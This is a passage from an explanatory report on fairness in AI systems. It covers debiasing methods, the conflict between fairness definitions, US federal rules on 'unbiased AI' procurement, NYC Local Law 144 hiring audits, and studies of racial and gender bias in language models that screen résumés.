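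For each word w, the software calculates Δ(w), the word's normal probability minus its probability in the second run. If Δ(w) is negative, the software multiplies the normal probability by e^(λΔ(w)), where λ sets the strength of the correction. It leaves the other words' probabilities unchanged, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In the earlier story about a nurse, the model gives "her" 90% and "his" 10%. If the announcement raises "her" to 96%, Δ is −0.06. With λ at 10, the probability of "her" falls to 83%. With λ at 50, it falls to 31%, so most of the nurses would be men. An even split needs a λ of about 37 here, but this method, unlike the image method, has no target, so a λ that corrects one sentence can overcorrect another.

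The researchers tested it on GPT-2 XL, using prompts likely to lead to offensive text. With λ at 50, the share of continuations that attacked someone's identity fell from 18.2% to 9.3%. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 17.5 to 19.2. With λ at 100, the share of such continuations fell to 6.5% and perplexity rose to 21.4. The method needs no training, but each kind of unwanted content requires another run of the model for every token.

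A 2022 survey by Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy compared five ways of reducing bias in language models of that period and rated this method the strongest. They also warned that better bias scores often came with worse language ability. A model with weaker language ability may score as less biased only because it no longer distinguishes stereotypes from other sentences.

Developers of current chatbots can simply instruct the model to avoid bias. Raman and colleagues quote an instruction from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which tells its model to keep its responses "socially unbiased and positive in nature". This takes almost no effort, but the instruction doesn't define "unbiased", so what counts as unbiased depends on the model.

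Training a model to avoid offensive content can also remove a useful ability. Some old American property deeds contain clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. Raman and colleagues point out that a model trained never to produce racist language may no longer be able to help people find those clauses.

### Three definitions that cannot all hold

All these methods need a definition of fairness to aim for, and the common definitions can conflict, as in the earlier example of four managerial posts. In the hiring example, let Y be 1 if an applicant is qualified and 0 if not. Let Ŷ be 1 if the tool selects the applicant and 0 if not, S the tool's score expressed as a probability, and A the applicant's group.

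- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Equalized odds requires equal selection rates among the qualified and also among the unqualified: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0.
- Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s. Of the applicants who score 0.7, 70% should be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

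The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why these goals conflict. Her argument uses four quantities for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of applicants who are qualified. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. For a tool that gives only yes-or-no decisions, equal PPVs across groups are the counterpart of calibration.

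Out of N applicants, the tool selects TPR × pN qualified ones. They make up a share PPV of everyone selected, so the number of unqualified people selected is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N unqualified applicants gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 applicants, with PPV and TPR both at 0.8.

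| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone selected | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The tool selects the same share of qualified applicants from both groups, and the people it selects are equally likely to be qualified. But an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from the other group, and the groups' overall selection rates differ widely.

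Each way of removing one disparity between the groups creates another. Raising group B's false-positive rate to 20% would mean selecting 160 of its unqualified applicants, and only half of the group's selected applicants would then be qualified. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping its PPV at 0.8 would mean selecting only 100 of its 500 qualified applicants. Equal selection rates of 50% would require selecting 500 people from group B, of whom at most 200 could be qualified.

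The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never selects an unqualified person. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

Both results bear on a dispute about COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups. The identity shows how both claims could be true.

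Satisfying the equation doesn't show that the measured base rates are fair. If managers have underrated people from group B for years, too few of them will look qualified in performance reviews. A tool could then satisfy the equation while repeating the managers' mistake.

### What changes for a general-purpose model

These definitions suit a hiring tool, but a false-positive rate has no obvious meaning for a poem or a picture of a dog walker.

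*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) makes a stronger claim: no general-purpose language model can satisfy the standard definitions in their rigorous sense, and better technical methods won't change that. Three of its reasons are:

- A developer can delete the "gender" column from a table of loan applicants, but ordinary text reveals gender, race and age in countless ways.
- Each use and each population has its own requirements, and one model serves too many of them to satisfy them all.
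- Fairness does not compose, meaning that a system built from fair parts may be unfair.

The last reason is that tools that each approve men and women at equal rates can produce unequal results when combined. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and two separate tools each approve 50 of the men and 50 of the women. An employer invites only applicants whom both tools approve. If the tools approve the same 50 men but entirely different women, the employer interviews 50 men and no women. Current AI products often link several models together, so this can happen even when each supplier has tested its own part.

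Under this argument, no one can certify that a model is fair in every use, but an employer can still choose a definition of fairness for one hiring tool and test whether the tool meets it.

Treating groups equally is sometimes a mistake. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) criticise treating fairness as blindness to group differences. The law sometimes distinguishes between groups. In the United States, for example, only men must register for a possible military draft. The harm a statement does can also depend on the group it describes, and calling Muslims terrorists may do more damage than calling girls terrorists.

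The researchers built a test of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. The right answer depends on the group in some questions but not in others, so a model can't do well by always treating groups differently or always treating them the same. They also separated questions of fact from questions of value, because a model that gets a law wrong needs a different remedy from one that makes a poor moral judgement. Tests of ten models showed that the ability to tell when group differences matter is separate from what other fairness tests measure, and that existing ways of reducing bias can weaken it.

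Gemini's pictures of Vikings fit this pattern. A model that varies race in every picture fails to distinguish requests that leave race open from those that determine it. A test that measured only diversity would have scored the Viking pictures highly.

Raman and colleagues conclude that nobody should prescribe one fair outcome for a general-purpose model. They want companies to collect and share the information that people need in order to judge each use:

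- Providers should study how their training decisions affect later uses, and disclose which companies they supply. They should still fix blatant faults, such as a dataset in which every picture of a group is offensive.
- Deployers should disclose what they use the model for, which groups their users belong to, and how the system adapts to each person. They should also test it before and after release.

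This fits current knowledge, since researchers still can't reliably predict how a bias in a base model will affect a product built on it. It also puts much of the work on the companies closest to the people affected. But Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure is not a remedy by itself. Collecting data on users' race or sexuality can endanger the people it is meant to protect, and companies may have commercial reasons to keep their customers secret. Even with perfect information, an employer would have to decide which of the three definitions to follow.

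### Who should appear in a picture of a nurse?

Google and its critics agreed that the historical pictures were wrong, but they disagree about requests that have no single right answer. Suppose 85% of a country's nurses are women. A developer could aim for 85% women in generated pictures of nurses to match the workforce, or for 50% so that viewers don't conclude that nursing is a job for women. If the developer does nothing, the model might draw women 98% of the time, which matches neither goal.

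People who favour adjusting the model argue that leaving it alone is also a choice, one that passes on any skew in the training data. A company with users on every continent also has no single workforce whose demographics its images should match.

Critics object that a company is using hidden settings to decide how society should look. In February 2024, many complained that Gemini downplayed or ignored white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. President Trump later made this objection federal policy in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which says that building social agendas into AI models can distort their accuracy. The order doesn't name Gemini, but it cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The practices it opposes include "manipulation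 of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt. A diversity instruction that every user could read might therefore be allowed, although the order's tone suggests agencies would not welcome it.

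In a related dispute over state laws, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026 about what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI (Inside Privacy, 2026). The FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), Colorado's law targeted "algorithmic discrimination", and the state had repealed it by mid-July.

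Opponents object to the government's role more than to accuracy as a goal. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television ads for sugary food aimed at children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

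Whether a fairness rule makes a tool less accurate depends on the rule. In the résumé simulation described earlier, hiding names from the model that wrote the summaries corrected an error by reducing the gap between otherwise identical candidates. Forcing equal selection rates on the two groups in the table above would make the tool select many more unqualified people, if the measured base rates were right. The FTC's complaint is much stronger against the second kind of rule than the first.

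### The federal purchasing rules in late 2026

The executive order left the details to the White House budget office, OMB, whose director set them out on December 11, 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles.

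Every vendor of a language model must supply its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback. For sensitive uses, an agency can ask for more, including:

- the system prompt and the filters that restrict output;
- the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics;
- any changes the developer made to comply with the rules of another government, which would cover state and foreign laws.

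Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The rules apply in full only to language models, although AI-generated images were one reason for them. Agencies must use the guidance for image generators "where practicable".

Individual agencies have since written their own instructions, including the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had more difficulty with its draft contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to it, partly because of the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

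The final clause is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the GSA removed most mentions of those principles, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The executive order had made vendors pay for removing a model after a violation, and the clause caps that cost at 25% of the affected order.

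The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. A company that makes every reasonable effort could therefore have its model suspended over a test whose criteria the government sets.

The Defense Department has kept closer to the original wording. Its memo of October 20, 2026 treats compliance with the two principles as mandatory and gives purchasing staff template language to adapt to each contract, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

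Both sets of rules may be temporary. The GSA clause took effect on October 19 as a departure from the agency's normal regulations, and a formal rulemaking has to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The OMB memo expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director extends it.

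## New York City's compulsory bias audits for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to measure how a hiring tool treats applicants of different sexes and races and to publish the results, but it doesn't set how fair the tool has to be. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, so there is now some evidence of what a compulsory audit achieves.

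### What employers have to do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lists three conditions for using an automated tool in hiring or promotion:

- The tool has had a bias audit within the past year.
- Information about the audit is publicly available.
- The employer has given candidates certain notices.

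The auditor must be independent, and the employer posts a summary of the results on its website. The notice tells candidates that a tool will assess them and on which qualifications and characteristics. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says candidates can "opt out" by requesting a different selection process. But Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. Other candidates who object to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

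Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as a maximum of $547,500 a year. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, applicant or job advert, so the real maximum is unclear. Employers can be fined for failing to audit, publish the results or give notice. An employer that publishes very poor results can keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

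### When a tool "substantially assists" a decision

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rule, a tool does this if the employer uses its score, ranking or other simplified output in one of three ways:

- as the only factor in the decision;
- as one of several factors, with more weight than any other;
- to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

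In this report's hiring example, the recruiter reads only the summaries of the highest-scoring applicants, so the score alone eliminates everyone else. The law probably covers that tool. A second employer might rent the same tool but have its recruiters read every application and give the score the same weight as experience and education. That employer could reasonably conclude that it needs no audit, even if the scores disadvantage the same people.

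Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. A tool that only writes summaries may fall outside the law, because a paragraph of prose doesn't fit the term "simplified output" well. Yet in the résumé simulation described earlier, most of the gap in interview rates probably came from the summaries.

### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy.

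The usual standard is the four-fifths rule, under which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.75 would therefore raise suspicion. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC calls this "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, like demographic parity, compares only overall selection rates.

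If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and four are women, the ratio for women is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

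### How easily chance produces a low ratio

With 20 candidates in each group, pass rates of 40% and 30% mean that eight men and six women passed. If one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.875. The table shows how often a tool that gave every candidate the same 35% chance of passing would still produce a ratio below 0.8 for one group or the other.

| Candidates in each group | Number passed | Impact ratio | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 from an even-handed tool |
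|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 and 6 | 0.75 | about 59% |
| 200 | 80 and 60 | 0.75 | about 10% |
| 2,000 | 800 and 600 | 0.75 | well under 0.1% |

So the same 0.75 is almost meaningless in the first row and strong evidence of a real difference in the last. Readers can check this themselves because, according to the National Law Review, employers must publish the number of applicants in each category. The four-fifths rule can also miss real differences. A ratio of 0.85 passes, but with many thousands of applicants, a gap that size would almost certainly not be due to chance.

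### Pooled data and small groups

Employers that use the same tool can pool their data for one audit, even across different jobs. This gives the auditor a bigger sample, but it can hide a problem at one employer or create an apparent problem where no employer has one.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
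| A and B pooled | 400 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Employer C | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Employer D | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 1.00 |
| C and D pooled | 460 of 1,000 | 140 of 1,000 | 0.30 |

Employer A passes women at half the rate it passes men, but this disparity doesn't show in the pooled figure. Employers C and D each treat men and women equally, but the pooled figure shows a large disparity against women because most of them applied to the more selective employer.

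An employer can rely on other companies' data only if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool, according to the National Law Review. Its own applicants may still be a tiny part of the combined data. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose the two main groups pass at 40% and 30%, and a third has 15 members among 1,000 applicants. If nine of the 15 pass, their 60% rate becomes the highest when they are included, and the other two groups' ratios fall from 1 and 0.75 to 0.67 and 0.5. If only one of the 15 passes, leaving the group out hides a ratio of 0.17. The exclusion has a good statistical reason, because a pass rate based on 15 people is very imprecise. But as a result, audits often give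 no ratios for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the ratios leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change a result. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them actually belong to the group in question, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

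passed/(known + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (passed + x)/(known + x).

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of the missing people, and the upper limit assumes that it passed them all.

Suppose a tool passed 200 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, so the published ratio is 1, but another 200 applicants didn't give their sex. If they were all women, the women's pass rate could be anywhere from 29% (200/700) to 57% (400/700), depending on how many of them passed. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's 40% could then be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.43.

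Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they studied lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Because of the missing data, the lowest possible value was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios, though the researchers consider this worst case unlikely. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. These figures make a published ratio of 0.9 much less reassuring, but they don't estimate how many tools discriminate.

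The researchers recommend that auditors also calculate selection rates for people with missing details, which the law doesn't require. If the tool had passed those applicants about as often as everyone else, a reader could at least rule out that it had rejected them all.

### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, while more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance.

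In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. Of the individual breakdowns by sex, race, or both, 23% contained a low ratio. In 41% of those, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of white applicants. The others had no clear pattern.

In the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. This looks more favorable but is compatible with the 53% figure, because one audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and they vary independently, an audit with 18 ratios has a 52% chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will occur by chance in small groups, so the 53% shouldn't be read as the share of discriminatory tools.

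Some audits contained no evidence about real applicants. The rule allows "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to give every group a similar rate, whatever the tool would have done. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

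More than half of the audits also had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. Some employers replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address, so the old figures disappeared unless someone had saved them.

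### How independent the auditors are

The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. This rule prevents the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an employer can still choose an auditor known for favorable findings. Gerchick and colleagues mention this risk of "opinion shopping" and suggest further work on licensing or accreditation.

One auditor in their sample gave tools an overall "pass", even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is suspicious but hard to interpret, because an employer whose tool failed might stop using it or not publish the audit. The auditor also had to invent its own pass mark, because the law doesn't set one.

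Identical figures also appeared in reports from different employers. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses, all by DCI Consulting Group. Pooled data may be an innocent explanation, but the reports didn't make the reason clear.

An independent auditor can do little without access to the hiring tool and its data. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, who hold the models and training data, but the city's rules bind only the employers. Auditors interviewed in other research described serious trouble getting the data they needed.

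Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Several would help outsiders find and compare results: a public archive, permanent copies of old audits, and a standard machine-readable format. Others would expand audits to cover more groups, give auditors deeper access, address missing data, and require audits to report disparities across the whole range of scores instead of only at the median. They also call for published guidelines for any overall verdict, and for disclosure of who in the company acts on the findings. The last recommendation is real enforcement, including registration of an audit before the employer starts using the tool.

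### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The study found no report for 95% of employers, but it can't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" decisions. It might have sent the notice by email, hidden the report in an obscure part of its website, or ignored the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

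Employers have an incentive not to publish their audits. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue under anti-discrimination law, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish voluntarily. Wright and colleagues suggest that employer discretion may also explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, since companies with bad results had the most reason not to publish. If so, published audits make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

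### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (Report 2024-N-6). According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

DCWP identified one problem among 32 companies with published audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The 17 potential violations have not been proven, and one company may account for several. The comparison also does not cover employers that published nothing.

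DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that DCWP received two complaints during the period. Even with a working hotline, a rejected applicant would rarely know that an unaudited tool had scored them.

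Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first". But according to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that the agency had used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

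DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, technical help with reviews, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, however well DCWP handles complaints.

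### A tougher agency in 2026

DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, and much more money. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, reported a record authorised staff of 561 in May, although only 409 posts were filled. He listed actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144.

Hiring tools may now get more attention. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) mentions AI-driven discrimination among the issues the agency is considering, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The agency also has a new Research and Analytics Division, which could help with the technical review that the Comptroller found lacking. These developments show greater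 capacity and interest, but they do not yet show results under this law.

The City Council is considering further changes. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (New York City Council, 2026) would create an AI oversight office within DCWP, with an online complaints portal. It was still in committee in June. Another bill, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this would amount to advance approval, even for low-risk software. Unlike Local Law 144, however, the bill would cover vendors.

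### The case for keeping the law

Much of the critics' evidence comes from audits that the law requires companies to publish. Without that requirement, Gerchick and colleagues would have had few audits to study, and nobody outside the companies would know that half of the audits contained a ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues have released their data for others to use. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the law also created a market for auditors and a place to try out methods, and other governments can learn from its mistakes.

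There is a reasonable case for having no pass mark. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, some employers would fail because of chance results in small groups, and all the others would have another reason to decide that their tools were out of scope. Before setting a threshold, it would be better to make it harder for employers to avoid audits this way, for example by requiring them to register every hiring tool and explain why any of them needs no audit.

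The case for the law is weakest on its benefit to applicants. The law's supporters hoped that people would use the audits to choose where to apply, and that employers would pick fairer tools as a result. But job seekers struggle to find the reports, and few are in a position to turn down an employer over an impact ratio. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

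### Rules in other states

State rules are diverging. Colorado had repealed its algorithmic discrimination law by mid-July 2026. That month, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described increasingly complex obligations for California employers that screen applicants with AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a California bill, SB 947, went to the governor with a signing deadline of September 30. It would stop employers from firing or disciplining workers based on AI alone. Since October 1, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs. As Mills describes them, neither measure would produce public figures on how hiring tools treat different groups. Mills also reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement against disparate impact,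 the kind of unequal result the four-fifths rule is meant to flag, contradicts federal employment law.

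## Testing language models that screen job applications

An impact ratio of 0.75 for women may mean that a hiring tool treats women worse, or that fewer of the women who applied were qualified. A paired test can separate these explanations. The tester gives the tool two applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group, usually the name, and compares the results. Any consistent difference must come from how the tool responds to that sign.

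Economists first used such tests on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two well-known examples. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants in Boston and Chicago got 50% more callbacks with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Testing a language model is much cheaper, and the tester can give it the same résumé under dozens of names.

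### Three experiments that disagree

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers so software can compare texts by meaning. They added names to 554 résumés and matched them against 571 job descriptions. For each job, the software selected the 10% of résumés closest to the description. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Résumés with White men's names did better than those with Black men's names in every test.

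The 85.1% is a share of tests and doesn't measure the size of the advantage, so a small but consistent gap counts as much as a large one.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found the opposite pattern, with models generally rating women and minority applicants slightly higher. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. Eight models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. According to the *Supplemental Material* for the published version, which covers 11 models, the rating differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points.

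*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) also found an advantage for Black and female applicants. The gaps were larger but appeared only when the prompt included realistic details about the job.

| | Wilson and Caliskan | Gaebler and colleagues | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three embedding models based on Mistral-7B | Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and four open models |
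| Applications | 554 résumés in nine occupations | 801 teaching applications | 111 IT résumés |
| Task | Select the 10% closest to a job description | Rate each applicant from 1 to 5 | Decide whether to interview, yes or no |
| Race | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests | Minority applicants rated slightly higher | Black applicants favoured by up to 12 points |
| Gender | Male names favoured in 51.9% of tests, female in 11.1% | Women rated slightly higher | Women favoured, generally by less |

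The type of model may explain part of the disagreement. Companies train chatbots further to make their answers more acceptable. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suspect that this training led models to favour women and minorities, but they didn't test the idea. Embedding models learn to match related texts, so they may keep more of the associations in ordinary writing.

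The results also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The original test is closer to what real applicants would experience, but it can't separate the effect of race from the effect of how common a name is.

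### Results for newer models

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job adverts, with one White and one Black candidate in each pair. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, passed White candidates more often by 2.12 percentage points. It passed only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White candidates. Seven significantly favoured Black candidates after a correction for testing 14 models, and two others did so only before the correction. The largest gap in favour of Black candidates was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B.

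The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for the older pattern comes from one model. Gaebler and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 rated women and minorities slightly higher, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model's age.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found almost no bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The study covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with 12 applications in each area tested under 40 names. In hiring, the pass rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain. Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but neither this nor any of the other 35 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction,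 36 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average.

These results are reassuring about short, plain prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models no information about the employer and turned off the models' reasoning where possible. Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias under simple conditions.

### How realistic details brought out bias

Karvonen and Marks first used simple prompts like those in earlier tests. In each prompt, they told the model to screen candidates and included one of four warnings against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

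The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture to the prompts, which still warned against bias. With details from Meta's public careers page, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

The effect was hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected Meta's language about diversity, but removing it made little difference. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

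The 12-point gap is the largest average across the four warnings, so it doesn't estimate the gap at a typical employer. The prompts also usually lacked a detailed job description, which a real screening tool would probably have.

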